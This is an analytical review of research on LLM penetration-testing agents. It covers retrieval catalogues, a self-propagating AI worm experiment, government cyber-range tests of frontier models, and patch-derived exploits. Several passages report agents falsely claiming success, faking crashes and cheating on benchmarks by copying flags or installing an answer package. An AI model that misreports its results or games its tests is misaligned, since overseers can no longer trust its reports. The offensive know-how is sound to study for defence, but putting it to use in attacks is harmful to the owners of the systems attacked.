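All of these comparisons depend on counting successes correctly, and agents do not reliably report their own results. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked the full records of 360 runs by hand. They are a different team from the one that built the verified store. They had given three systems the identifiers of 20 published vulnerabilities and a specific piece of evidence to retrieve from each target, such as the contents of a file. Each system ran three times on every target with GPT-4.1 and three times with GPT-5.1.

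The systems reported success in 132 runs, but Zhuocheng Yu and colleagues confirmed only 69, so nearly half of the reported successes were false. In some cases the agent treated an odd server response as proof, and in others it guessed the answer. The researchers also rejected runs in which the agent got its evidence through something other than the assigned vulnerability. A real attacker would not care which vulnerability worked, so the number of useful break-ins may have been somewhat higher than 69.

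False reports can distort an ablation in either direction. Suppose the true success rate is *s*, and the agent falsely reports success in a fraction *f* of the runs that fail. Then:

reported rate = *s* + *f*(1 − *s*)

In the 360 runs, *f* was 63/291, or about 22%. If *f* is the same with and without a catalogue, the reported gain is (1 − *f*) times the true gain, or 78% of it. A true rise from 20% to 40% would appear as a rise from 37% to 53%. But a catalogue could also change *f*. A passage that describes what a successful attack looks like might make an agent more likely to report success when it has failed. If *f* rose from 10% to 30% while the true success rate stayed at 20%, the reported rate would rise from 28% to 44%, and the catalogue would falsely appear to add 16 points.

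Peng and colleagues avoided this by counting a flag only if it matched the one they had planted. False flags still affected their scores, because an agent stops working once it reports a flag as found. Three systems decoded a line of text on one challenge's home page, treated it as the flag and stopped the attack. Another agent planted a dummy flag to test a weakness, then mistook it for the real one when the text came back. Stronger models made the same kind of error. CTFSOLVER reported a false flag when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6, as did XBow-Competition on GPT-5.2.

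### Why the results disagree

The tests of CyberStrikeAI by two teams come closest to a direct comparison. It found two more flags after Peng and colleagues removed its own knowledge base, but exploited 14 or 15 fewer targets without Liwei Yu and colleagues' verified store. The agent's design is unlikely to explain the difference, since both teams used the same open-source system, though perhaps not the same version. They used different collections, kinds of target and models, and any of these could explain it.

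Checking that stored techniques work seems to matter a good deal. The store that raised success by 20 points or more held checked procedures, and CTFSOLVER's one clear benefit came from an exploit that worked as stored. Public exploit code often does not work. Mai and colleagues picked one repository at random for each of 30 vulnerabilities, packaged the code and tried it by hand. Of the 30 exploits, 19 worked. When they left the usage example out of the information that guided the packaging, only seven did. An agent that retrieves unchecked code may waste many steps on an exploit that could never run, and may then wrongly conclude that the target is safe.

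The size of a collection does little by itself to explain the results. TermiAgent's large collection of almost 2,500 exploits helped. CHECKMATE got the greatest savings from the same kinds of tools that the retrieval system searched. A large collection becomes a problem when the agent has to find the right entry by similarity of meaning, because it contains more entries that look right but aren't.

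A collection can be accurate and still contain nothing useful about the target. The best evidence comes from the experiment by Peng and colleagues, which kept the model, the system and the scoring the same. CTFSOLVER captured two flags with its collection and none without it on the one challenge for which the collection had an exact match. Removing the collection did not change the combined score on the other 21 challenges. In some runs, near matches were harmful. For example, passages that covered the right kind of flaw in too little detail led the agent to rule it out.

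To be useful, an exact match also has to explain how to carry out the attack. Zhuocheng Yu and colleagues told their agents which vulnerability to exploit, which is roughly what a perfect search of the CVE list would provide. Even so, the agents succeeded in only 19% of runs. One agent connected the identifier to the wrong program and spent its time looking for pages that were not there.

Whether a catalogue can contain an exact match depends on the task. Most of the challenges that Peng and colleagues used were websites built for testing, with flaws that no catalogue had recorded, so a catalogue could offer only general techniques. The targets in the experiments by Liwei Yu and colleagues and by Mai and colleagues all had published vulnerabilities, which meant a catalogue could hold a complete solution. This difference explains most of the disagreement between the ablations. Organisations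 usually run both standard software and their own websites. A catalogue should help an attacker most against the standard software, but installing fixes promptly would remove much of that advantage.

Stronger models did not consistently gain less from a catalogue, as we would expect if catalogues mainly made up for weak models. The small Qwen3-30B gained about 15 points, but the much stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points or more. DeepSeek v3.2, which falls between them in strength, gained almost nothing on most systems. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro also gained nearly the same amount when both had the same catalogue and the same targets.

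The choice of model still matters. XBow-Competition scored 77 with DeepSeek v3.2, 99 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 55 with GPT-5.2, and these differences were larger than the effect of removing any of the six knowledge bases. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also exploited the web server flaw more reliably than DeepSeek did, perhaps because they had learned more about it in training. Claude Code got into its targets without retrieval, so retrieval could only make it faster.

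Mai and colleagues ran TermiAgent on a model with about 4 billion parameters, small enough for an ordinary graphics card, and it got into 137 of the 230 targets. With GPT-5, it got into only 91. A harness that supplies exploits and organises the agent's memory can apparently make up for a very weak model, although TermiAgent got into only 67 targets with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Mai and colleagues removed the exploits only from the 30-billion-parameter version, so their results do not show how much of the small models' success came from the exploits and how much from the memory.

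To estimate how a catalogue's value changes as models improve, researchers would have to remove the same catalogue from a weak model and a strong one, and test both on targets that neither always solves. None of the five teams did this across a wide range of models, and the models in their ablations all date from 2025 or earlier.

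## Knowledge supplied and knowledge already learned

Small language models have done badly in most tests of attacking ability, and evaluators have often concluded that they are too limited to be dangerous. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue instead that small models fail mainly because they lack information, which a harness can supply. If so, a catalogue should help attackers with weak models most, but the ablations could not settle whether it does.

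Guan and colleagues use "information" to mean both the facts a model learned in training and the facts it receives while it works, as distinct from its ability to reason and make decisions. A small model retains fewer technical details from training. In their example, it might correctly work out that a website passes visitors' input straight to its database, but lack the details needed to write an input that exploits this. A larger model could write one from memory. Guan and colleagues think supplying the missing detail also acts as a cue that helps the small model use related things it learned in training and work out the rest of the attack.

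Small models matter because a model that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) can run on a stolen machine, beyond any company's control. An attacker who uses one of the strongest models usually depends on a company that can refuse requests or close the account.

### A worm that plans its own attacks

A worm is malware that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. Traditional worms such as WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017, can use only the exploits their makers built in, so installing the right fixes stops them. Guan and colleagues built a research worm in which a language model examines each machine and decides how to attack it. The model is an unmodified open-weight one from 2025 that fits on one GPU.

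The harness's attack catalogue has two parts. The first is a curated library of guidance on attack techniques, from which the harness selects what suits the situation. If a database error message appears, for example, it selects advice on attacking databases. The second is a retrieval system that searches documented vulnerabilities and methods for exploiting them whenever the model generates a new hypothesis about a machine's weakness.

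The harness also performs many tasks that have little to do with catalogues. It divides the attack into stages, records what the agent has found, and simplifies the output of other programs so that the model can understand it. It checks that each stage has succeeded before the next begins, and makes the model abandon an approach that keeps failing.

The test network was isolated from the internet and had 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows computers and devices such as a printer and a camera. Each had at least one deliberate weakness, either a published vulnerability or a more general mistake, such as a default password. Guan and colleagues ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, starting with one copy of the worm and giving it no human help.

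| Result | Average machines per run | Share of the 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Worm identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Worm gained administrator access | 23.1 | 70% |
| Worm launched a copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% |

Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but they divided the number exploited, 23.1, by the 31.3 weaknesses it identified. Dividing by all 33 machines gives 70%. Their figure for copying, 61.8%, is a share of the whole network. The error makes little difference to the result. A set-up fault also slightly lowered the worm's score by making one machine impossible to exploit in ten of the runs.

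Single attempts failed much more often than one would expect from these averages. Guan and colleagues give a success rate of 44% for exploitation, but their counts for individual machines add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. The higher figure may cover only attempts in which the worm had already identified the weakness. The worm did well overall because its copies kept returning to machines that earlier attacks had failed to compromise. It compromised the easiest machine in all 15 attempts and the hardest in only one of 54.

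The reasons for these failures partly support the claim about information. In 66% of the failures at the exploitation stage, the worm had identified the right weakness and chosen a suitable technique, but carried it out incorrectly. It wrote faulty code, gave a tool the wrong settings, or failed to use the result of one step in the next. Guan and colleagues conclude that imprecision held the worm back more than poor strategy did. But more information may not fix imprecision. A model that has the right instructions and still writes faulty code needs more skill or a ready-made tool.

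Ready-made tools can make a worm much better at copying itself. The model consistently made errors when it tried to install the worm's software on a new machine by itself. Guan and colleagues then built tools for the usual steps, leaving the model to handle anything unexpected, and the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over.

### Vulnerabilities published after training

Three of the 33 machines had vulnerabilities that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm gained administrator access in 41 of 67 attempts on these machines (61%). On two of them, the new flaw let an ordinary Linux user take full control. With only one document of publicly available instructions, the worm succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts on those two machines.

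These two machines are the experiment's best evidence that supplied knowledge mattered. The model could not have learned about the flaws in training and, at its size, is very unlikely to have discovered them by itself. Without the document, its success rate would probably have been close to zero. The third machine, where the worm succeeded in 13 of 27 attempts, is less clear because its flaw was a missing login check, which an agent might find through ordinary exploration.

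The document explained how to exploit the flaws, rather than just announcing that they existed. In the test by Zhuocheng Yu and colleagues, agents that received only a vulnerability's identifier did far worse, although that test used other models and targets. So the worm's results on new vulnerabilities measure what a model can do once someone has published a method.

### How much did the library contribute?

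The library's contribution on the other 30 machines is unknown, because Guan and colleagues report no run without it. Their one ablation instead tested whether a copy of the worm could set up its own language model on a captured GPU, which it did in 22 of 32 attempts.

They also grouped the machines by whether the worm could use Metasploit, and found similar success rates in both groups. They take this as evidence that the worm can put together an attack without a ready-made module. But the groups contained different machines with different weaknesses, so the comparison cannot show how the worm would have done on the same machines without Metasploit. It also does not measure the effect of the library of guidance, which the worm had in both cases.

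In another of their comparisons, once the worm had identified a weakness, it succeeded 52% of the time against published vulnerabilities and 55% against general mistakes, such as a badly configured website, averaged across machines. This hints that exact matches in the catalogue were not decisive, because otherwise the worm should have done better against the published vulnerabilities. However, those vulnerabilities may have been harder to exploit, in which case the catalogue could have helped a great deal without pushing their success rate above the rate for general mistakes.

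The experiment therefore shows that a small model with this harness was enough to take over most of a vulnerable network, but not how much of the success came from the library. The notes and the tools could have contributed more than the library did. In the TermiAgent ablation, which also used a fairly small model, removing the memory method lost the agent more than twice as many targets as removing the repackaged exploits did.

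The harness also makes it hard to separate information from reasoning. Guan and colleagues observed that small models retry exploits that have already failed, and try to gain administrator rights before they have got into the machine. The harness prevents many of these errors of judgement by controlling the order of the stages and ruling out failed approaches. A model that needs this much help with planning probably lacks more than information. To separate their effects, researchers could give the model the full library without the planning rules, and the planning rules without the library.

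The network was also easier to attack than most real ones. Every machine had an exploitable weakness and could connect directly to every other machine. Three of them came with login details for the worm to use. The network had no antivirus software, active firewall or intrusion detection system. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the worm could find a few weak machines on a mostly secure network, or keep going while defenders tried to stop it.

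Active defence could make a large difference, because the worm was slow and easy to notice. It took about five days to reach half the network, since each target required hundreds of calls to the model. It also left consistent traces, partly because Guan and colleagues deliberately gave it no means of hiding. They expect faster hardware and better models to give defenders less time to respond, and warn that a real attacker could direct the model to avoid detection.

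### Do stronger models need less help?

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, compared the effect of more documentation with that of a better model. They tested five attack systems on 104 website challenges. One of them, PentestGPT, solved 27% with GPT-4o, and 38% after the researchers added documentation and instructions for tools it had lacked. With GPT-5 and no added documentation, it solved 42%, so the newer model helped this system slightly more than the documentation did.

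Deng and colleagues think that retrieving tool documentation mostly makes up for gaps that disappear as models improve. They point out that the spread between the five systems' scores fell from 12 points with GPT-4o (27% to 39%) to 9 points with GPT-5 (40% to 49%).

However, their results give little sign that retrieval itself became less useful. Of the five systems, they list only PentestAgent as using retrieval. It was five points behind the leader with GPT-4o but came first with GPT-5. The systems differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that retrieval helped the stronger model more, but it makes it hard to argue from the same figures that a stronger model no longer benefits from retrieval.

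Peng and colleagues' comparison is better evidence that an agent can manage without a specialised collection. Two plain coding agents scored 72 and 69, above most of the specialised attack systems. LuaN1aoAgent and CTFSOLVER did better, but they stayed ahead of the coding agents even without their knowledge bases, so their lead must have come mainly from other parts of their design.

### Failures of planning

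Missing knowledge caused fewer than half of the failures that Deng and colleagues examined. They read the records of 200 unsuccessful attempts, 40 from each of the five systems, and classified them by cause.

| Cause of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Missing tool or incorrect command | 26% |
| Misread output or gap in knowledge | 16% |
| Forgetting earlier findings | 18% |
| Committing too early to one approach | 16% |
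| Exploring at length without ever attacking | 12% |
| Failing to link the steps of an attack | 12% |

Deng and colleagues believe that better tools and documentation can fix the problems in the top two rows, which make up 42% of the total. The other 58% are planning failures, in which the agent used its tools successfully but then lost track of the task, for example by forgetting a password it had found earlier.

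The share of failures that better tools can fix depends heavily on the length of the attack. Most of the website challenges took one to three steps, and better tools resolved 68% of the failures. Deng and colleagues also used a practice network of five Windows machines, where a successful attack took five to ten steps. On that network, 79% of failures persisted however good the tools were. A catalogue that helps an agent break into a single website may therefore be little help in attacking a whole company.

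Specialised knowledge helped somewhat on the Windows network. Cochise, which has methods designed for such networks, took over two of the five machines when it ran on GPT-5, while each of the other four systems took over one. But on 13 separate practice machines, Cochise took over only four with any of the models, while the other systems took over seven or eight with GPT-5.

Deng and colleagues built PentestGPT v2 to deal with failures of planning. It estimates how difficult each line of attack will be, based on how many steps remain, how strong the evidence is, how much of the model's input space is already full, and how often similar attempts have succeeded. It drops approaches that look too difficult. PentestGPT v2 gained control of four of the five Windows machines. Its tools and stored skills helped most on short tasks, while its planning method and memory produced the gains on longer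 ones.

The line between knowledge and planning is not completely clear. Experienced testers plan well partly because they know which approaches usually work, and a catalogue can record some of that knowledge. Peng and colleagues credited write-ups of complete attacks with helping models link steps. An agent that commits too early to a poor approach may not know of a better one, so the right reference material might prevent some of the failures that Deng and colleagues attributed to planning.

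A review of 111 studies from 2025 and 2026, described in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026), also found problems between the stages of an attack. Agents could handle separate stages but often lost track of passwords, sessions and routes through the network when moving from one to the next. When agents failed to move between machines, the reviewers usually traced the failure to an outdated picture of the network. A catalogue cannot correct that, because it contains no information about the network under attack.

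One system in the review, Incalmo, did much better, reaching its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks, compared with three for the best alternative. Guan and colleagues attribute this to its harness, which its designers had reorganised around the stages of an attack. They also cite the result as support for their view that the harness now limits agents more than the model does. However, organising an attack better is different from supplying more attack techniques.

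### A network with no planted route

The strongest models of late 2026 seem to have overcome many of these planning problems. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from its hardest test network so far. The designers of earlier test networks built in a route for the model to find. Zero Energy has no such route, and its security controls are stronger.

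According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute then tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
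|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Progress on these tests has been fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that a later version of the model succeeded in only six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Eight months after that first success, two models completed a much harder network on every attempt.

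Nobody had planted a route through Zero Energy, so no catalogue could have described the solution. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen on its earlier networks. They may still have used standard techniques for individual steps, but they had to choose and combine them on their own. If the institute gave all three models the same harness, the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol must come from the models themselves.

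This result also weakens Deng and colleagues' claim that better models alone will not remove planning failures. They based it on much older models, which failed at the kind of long, connected attack that a network like Zero Energy requires. But their practice network and Zero Energy are different tests, and the institute's harness may have helped with planning too.

The test had important limits. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show which requests the public versions will carry out. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. As in the worm experiment, nobody tried to remove the attackers.

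Even these models often fail against other targets. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38%), up from 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the most difficult category. A catalogue might still help with tasks like these, since even a strong model fails most of them.

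### Catalogues in the training data

An agent that succeeds without a catalogue may still depend on what its model learned from catalogues in training. Testing a strong model with and without a catalogue could therefore show almost no benefit from supplying one, even if published attack knowledge had contributed a great deal to the model's ability.

That contribution is very hard to measure. Training data also includes software documentation, source code and general programming material, and a capable model might work out many attack techniques from these. To isolate the catalogues' effect, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models, one of them without any attack catalogues, which would be expensive at the scale of the strongest models. Removing the catalogues completely would also be difficult, because other websites quote and summarise them.

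Supplied knowledge is hardest to replace when a vulnerability is newer than the model, whether the model is strong or weak. However, a strong model may need only a short public notice to work out an attack, or may find the flaw without one. The worm's small model, by contrast, had published instructions.

A catalogue of older techniques may not help someone with a weak model for long. Attackers who want a model that no company can switch off have to use open-weight models. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that these trail the best closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability. Models small enough for a single GPU are probably further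 behind. Even so, if the gap stays near this size, a catalogue of established techniques would give attackers with open models an advantage only until newer open models have learned most of what it contains.

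## Recombining known methods and inventing new ones

GPT-6.2 Astra got through Zero Energy by a route that nobody had planned, though it may have used a standard technique at every step. The attack could fairly be called either an invention or a recombination of known methods, but both descriptions are too broad. An agent that links ten known methods across a network has to work out far more for itself than one that runs a stored exploit, although both depend on recorded knowledge.

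Researchers have already replaced other yes-or-no questions about attacks with scales. *ExploitBench* (2026), a test based on flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript, divides exploit building into 16 stages and measures each separately. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) rates how much of a task an agent completes without human help, using levels modelled on those for self-driving cars. Neither scale measures novelty, because an agent could build a complete exploit without human help by following published instructions.

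### From replay to invention

A scale of novelty can start from how much of the attack already existed before the agent began.

| Step | What already exists | What the agent adds | Equivalent in cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | A working exploit for this kind of target | An address and a few settings | Following a recipe |
| Adaptation | An exploit or instructions for a similar target | Changes that make it work here | Adjusting a recipe for a different oven |
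| Linking | Several known methods | A selection, an order, and a way to use each result in the next step | Planning a meal of several courses |
| Derivation | A fix or warning that gives something away about a flaw | The details of the flaw and a way to exploit it | Working out a recipe from the list of ingredients |
| New vulnerability of a known type | Knowledge of a common kind of mistake | A place where someone has made it | Creating a new curry |
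| New type of vulnerability | Knowledge of how the technology works | The idea that some accepted behaviour is a weakness | Discovering a new way to preserve food |

CTFSOLVER attacked a web server by replaying exploit code from its own collection. Agents without that code had to adapt what they knew about the same flaw, and most failed. Linking known methods is difficult too. Peng and colleagues examined runs on a challenge that required combining several flaws, and only about 17% completed the chain. In the others, the agent missed one of the flaws or could not combine them.

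Most new vulnerabilities are familiar mistakes in new places, and agents can now find them. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. New types of vulnerability are much rarer. One example is Spectre, which researchers announced in January 2018. Processors save time by guessing which calculations a program will need and starting them early. The researchers showed that an attacker could learn secrets from the wrong guesses, even though the processor discards their results. Other researchers then found many related flaws.

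The scale measures novelty, not difficulty. An agent may need only minutes to find an unrecorded beginner's mistake on a new website, but many hours to link known methods across a well-defended network. One attack can also involve several steps of the scale. For example, an agent might replay an exploit to get into a network and then use a new vulnerability to take control of it.

### New to whom?

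Margaret Boden was a British cognitive scientist who used computer programs to study how people come up with ideas. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she calls a valuable idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before.

If a model finds a vulnerability without any reference material, and a catalogue already lists it, the discovery could be psychologically creative but not historically creative by Boden's definitions. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* but compares sleep to someone mending a torn sleeve, as Shakespeare did. Boden would call the girl creative, but perhaps not if an adult had steered the conversation and already mentioned some of the key ideas.

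Training may give a model that kind of help. A discovery is new to the model only if neither its training data nor its input contained the answer, and outsiders can rarely inspect the training data of the strongest models.

A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, but a criminal or a government may have used it for years, so finding one does not prove that nobody had found it before. Zero-days seem to stay secret for a long time. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year, though AI agents may be raising that rate.

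If a model links ten techniques from a catalogue in an order that nobody has used, the sequence is historically new, but this kind of novelty is easy to achieve. A catalogue of 1,000 techniques allows 1,000 × 999 × … × 991, or about 10³⁰, sequences of ten different techniques, and nobody will try more than a tiny fraction of them. Almost any long attack on a real network is the first of its kind if we describe it in enough detail. The sequence must also be valuable to be creative in Boden's sense, which for an attacker means that it works.

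Boden also distinguishes three ways of having new ideas. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within a style of thinking that has its own rules, such as a national cuisine or a theory in chemistry. Transformational creativity changes one of those rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Her example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, who broke the rule that all molecules like benzene had to be strings of carbon atoms by suggesting that benzene was a ring.

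The ten-step attack may be better described as exploratory than combinational. Each technique works only under certain conditions, and earlier steps have to create the conditions for later ones. These conditions limit which sequences of techniques work, much as a grammar limits which strings of words are sentences. Finding a new vulnerability of a known type is also exploratory. Spectre comes closer to transformation, because it changed what security researchers counted as a weakness. However, Boden concedes that no clear line separates exploration from transformation, since even a trivial change of rule makes something new possible. Spectre was also only partly new, because it relied on an older technique, inferring secrets from small differences in timing, to read what the processor had leaked.

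### Exploits worked out from patches

Exploits that attackers derive from patches are the borderline case between recombining known methods and inventing new ones. A patch is a published fix, and comparing the software before and after it can show where the flaw was. For example, if the new version of an online shop refuses orders for fewer than one item, a customer could guess that the old version accepted an order for minus three shirts, and perhaps paid out a refund for them. The shop's programmers already knew about the flaw, but the customer worked out how to exploit it without being told.

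Researchers partly automated this work long before language models could do it. In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, defined the problem in terms of an original program *P*, a patched version *P*′, and a rule φ that classes each run as safe or unsafe. The task is to find an input *x* for which:

φ(*P*(*x*)) = unsafe and φ(*P*′(*x*)) = safe

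Their system compared the two versions to find the checks the patch had added. It then wrote a formula describing the inputs that would reach a new check and fail it. A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula, produced a candidate input to try on the old version. The researchers generated exploits for five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes. They knew of no public exploit for three of the flaws.

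The method covered only flaws that a patch fixes by adding a check on input. *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), a review by the security company Errata Security, argued that the paper was overstated because the method automated just one of the many steps towards a working exploit. Brumley and colleagues did count any input that broke the safety rule as an exploit, even if it only caused a crash. But one of their inputs exposed protected files, and with repeated attempts they took control of three of the programs. The criticism therefore applies better to the method's narrow scope than to its results.

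Language models can handle a much wider range of patches. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, their employer, on flaws that were already public but some users had not yet fixed. For 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, they gave each model the changed code and copies of the engine from before and after the fix, but not the test Mozilla's developers had written to check the fix. Claude Mythos Preview made the old version crash for 14 of the flaws and built exploits that ran its own code for eight. These tests used the engine by itself, so attacking the whole browser would have taken more work.

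The models had no source code for 21 flaws in the core of Windows. Mythos Preview caused crashes with 18 of them and took full control of the machine with eight, at an average cost of about $2,000 per takeover. Turning a crash into control is hard for many models. On *ExploitBench*, publicly available models reached the faulty code for nearly every flaw but almost never took control, while an unreleased model ran its own code with 18 of 41 flaws.

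By October 2026, an attacker could do some of this with a model that anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 each. Even so, Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change so far in how soon attacks follow a flaw's disclosure.

An exploit derived from a patch may be historically new even though the flaw is already known. How much an agent achieved depends on how much the patch revealed, just as Boden's judgement of the girl depends on the adult's hints. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC*, gave an agent 100 patches for the core of Linux and no internet access. It reproduced 56 of the flaws, where reproducing a flaw meant triggering a crash, not building a full exploit. They also sorted the patches by what the developer's accompanying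 note revealed.

| What the note revealed | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|
| No mention of a flaw that someone could trigger | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| A flaw, but not how to trigger it | 44 of 79 (56%) |
| A flaw and the steps that trigger it | 6 of 8 (75%) |

Two of these groups are small, so chance could explain the trend. But the agent succeeded nearly half the time even with the least informative notes, so the changed code must often have been enough. *PoCEvolve* (2026), another study of exploits derived from patches, found that in practice the code change is often the only information available.

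Agents may sometimes need even less. A developer quoted in Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) used AI agents to find an exploit after learning only roughly what it concerned, and could have used it well before the public patch. The vaguer the hint, the closer deriving an exploit from it comes to discovering one unaided. Being told that a large program contains a flaw somewhere is no help in finding it, because that is almost always true.

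### How an experiment can show invention

To show that an agent invented something, researchers have to rule out that it remembered the answer or looked it up. One precaution is to use vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training ended. All 21 Windows flaws met this condition, as did three of those in the worm experiment. The relevant date is when the first trace of a flaw became public, which may be before the official announcement. Mozilla, for example, publishes fixes in its source code before it ships them to users, with a median gap of 19 days for the flaws Xiao and colleagues studied. A late date also rules out only memory of that particular flaw, since the model may have learned about a similar one.

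Pu and colleagues compared an agent's success on flaws from before and after its model's training cutoff. The agent reproduced 34 of 58 older flaws (58.6%) and 22 of 42 newer ones (52.4%). Its success with the newer flaws shows that it did not depend on remembering published exploits. But the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points either way, so memory could still have helped a good deal with the older flaws.

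Researchers can also run the agent with and without a catalogue of known techniques. If it succeeds without the catalogue against a flaw discovered after its training, it probably worked out the attack itself. If it succeeds only with the catalogue, the researchers need to check what it retrieved. The attack was close to replay if the agent found complete instructions, but the agent had to work out much more itself if it found only a general account of similar flaws.

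The records of each run can also expose false successes. Pu and colleagues found four cases in which the agent used debugging tools to fake a crash, and counted them as failures. Xiao and colleagues had a language model read the records of the Windows attacks and confirm that each takeover used the assigned flaw. A takeover through an unknown flaw would have been more original, but it would not have shown that the model could work from a patch.

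When an agent reports a vulnerability that nobody has published, researchers have no known answer to compare it with. Lbath and colleagues count a discovery as correct if the software's maintainer, its vendor or an independent check confirms it. The agent must also have found the flaw without anyone directing it to a suspected one, and flaws that organisers planted for a test count only as benchmark evidence. Most of the agent's reports must be valid too, because otherwise it could get credit for a few lucky finds among the many invalid reports that maintainers now receive.

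Lbath and colleagues conclude that, by these standards, agents could find, prove and fix vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention by October 2025. They did not require the type of vulnerability to be new, so their conclusion does not cover the top step of the scale.

### Benchmarks whose answers are public

Many widely used tests cannot show whether a model can invent new methods, because the challenges and their solutions have been online for years. A model that read a solution in training can repeat it and score as if it had solved the problem. Researchers call this contamination. An agent with web access can also cheat by looking up the solution during the test.

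In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) looked for both problems in models from 2025 and earlier. Their agents solved 14.4% of challenges from old contests but only 6.3% in live contests, which had no solutions yet. Contamination may explain the gap, but the live contests may also have been harder. In another test, Lee and colleagues told agents not to use prior knowledge of the old challenges, and the success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. Chance could explain a drop of that size, and the instruction may also have discouraged the agents from using legitimate knowledge.

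The evidence of cheating is stronger. Web search raised one agent's success rate on the old challenges from 12.6% to 24.1%, and Lee and colleagues counted 71 attempts to cheat in its logs. In 63 of them, the agent copied the flag from an outside source. In one case, it installed a software package that contained the answers to the whole benchmark.

Some developers deliberately train models on contest solutions. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a model that improved by 13.1 percentage points across three standard benchmarks after training on 6,188 write-ups from 543 competitions. The model may have learned general lessons from the write-ups, but it may also have seen solutions to some of the test challenges. The survey recommends standard procedures for keeping training and test material apart.

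Public solutions do not always raise scores. In *AICrypto* (2025), a test of cryptography skills, models tended to do worse on the 85 challenges with official solutions online than on the 65 without. This is some evidence against contamination, unless the challenges with solutions were harder.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence by tracing individual runs to see how six models obtained their flags on 240 challenges. The records showed a real exploit behind 62% to 87% of the flags, depending on the benchmark. Some of the others were also obtained without cheating. Human reviewers checked 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's own reasoning, and judged that the agent had worked out 115 of them and recalled nine. But a real exploit does not prove that an agent invented the method, because the agent might have followed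 a published solution it remembered.

### If the agent already had the methods

A sceptic might argue that an agent with a catalogue cannot invent an attack, because it already has the methods. The argument runs as follows:

1. The agent's catalogue or training supplied every method in the attack.
2. An attack consists only of its methods.
3. An agent invents something only if it adds something that nobody supplied.
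4. Therefore, the agent invented nothing.

The first two premises are hard to combine because they rely on different meanings of "method". If a method is a broad kind of behaviour, like a technique in ATT&CK, the first premise is nearly always true. For example, ATT&CK's technique for breaking in through a flaw in an internet-facing program covers zero-days as well as known flaws. But the second premise is then false, since an attack also needs a particular flaw and working code. If a method is an exact procedure for an exact target, the second premise is more plausible, but the first is seldom true of a whole attack.

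Even with exact procedures, the second premise leaves out the work of selecting and ordering them. Boden thought combining ideas was the hardest kind of creativity for a computer, because generating endless combinations is easy but generating mostly valuable ones takes a rich store of knowledge. Language models have far more of that knowledge than the programs of 2009 did, but some still struggle with combination. In several attempts on Windows, Claude Opus 4.8 obtained the main building blocks of an exploit, including ways to read and change memory at will, but could not link them into a takeover. Mythos Preview achieved a takeover using eight flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that Anthropic's greatest concern about Mythos Preview was its ability to both make such building blocks and combine them into complete attacks.

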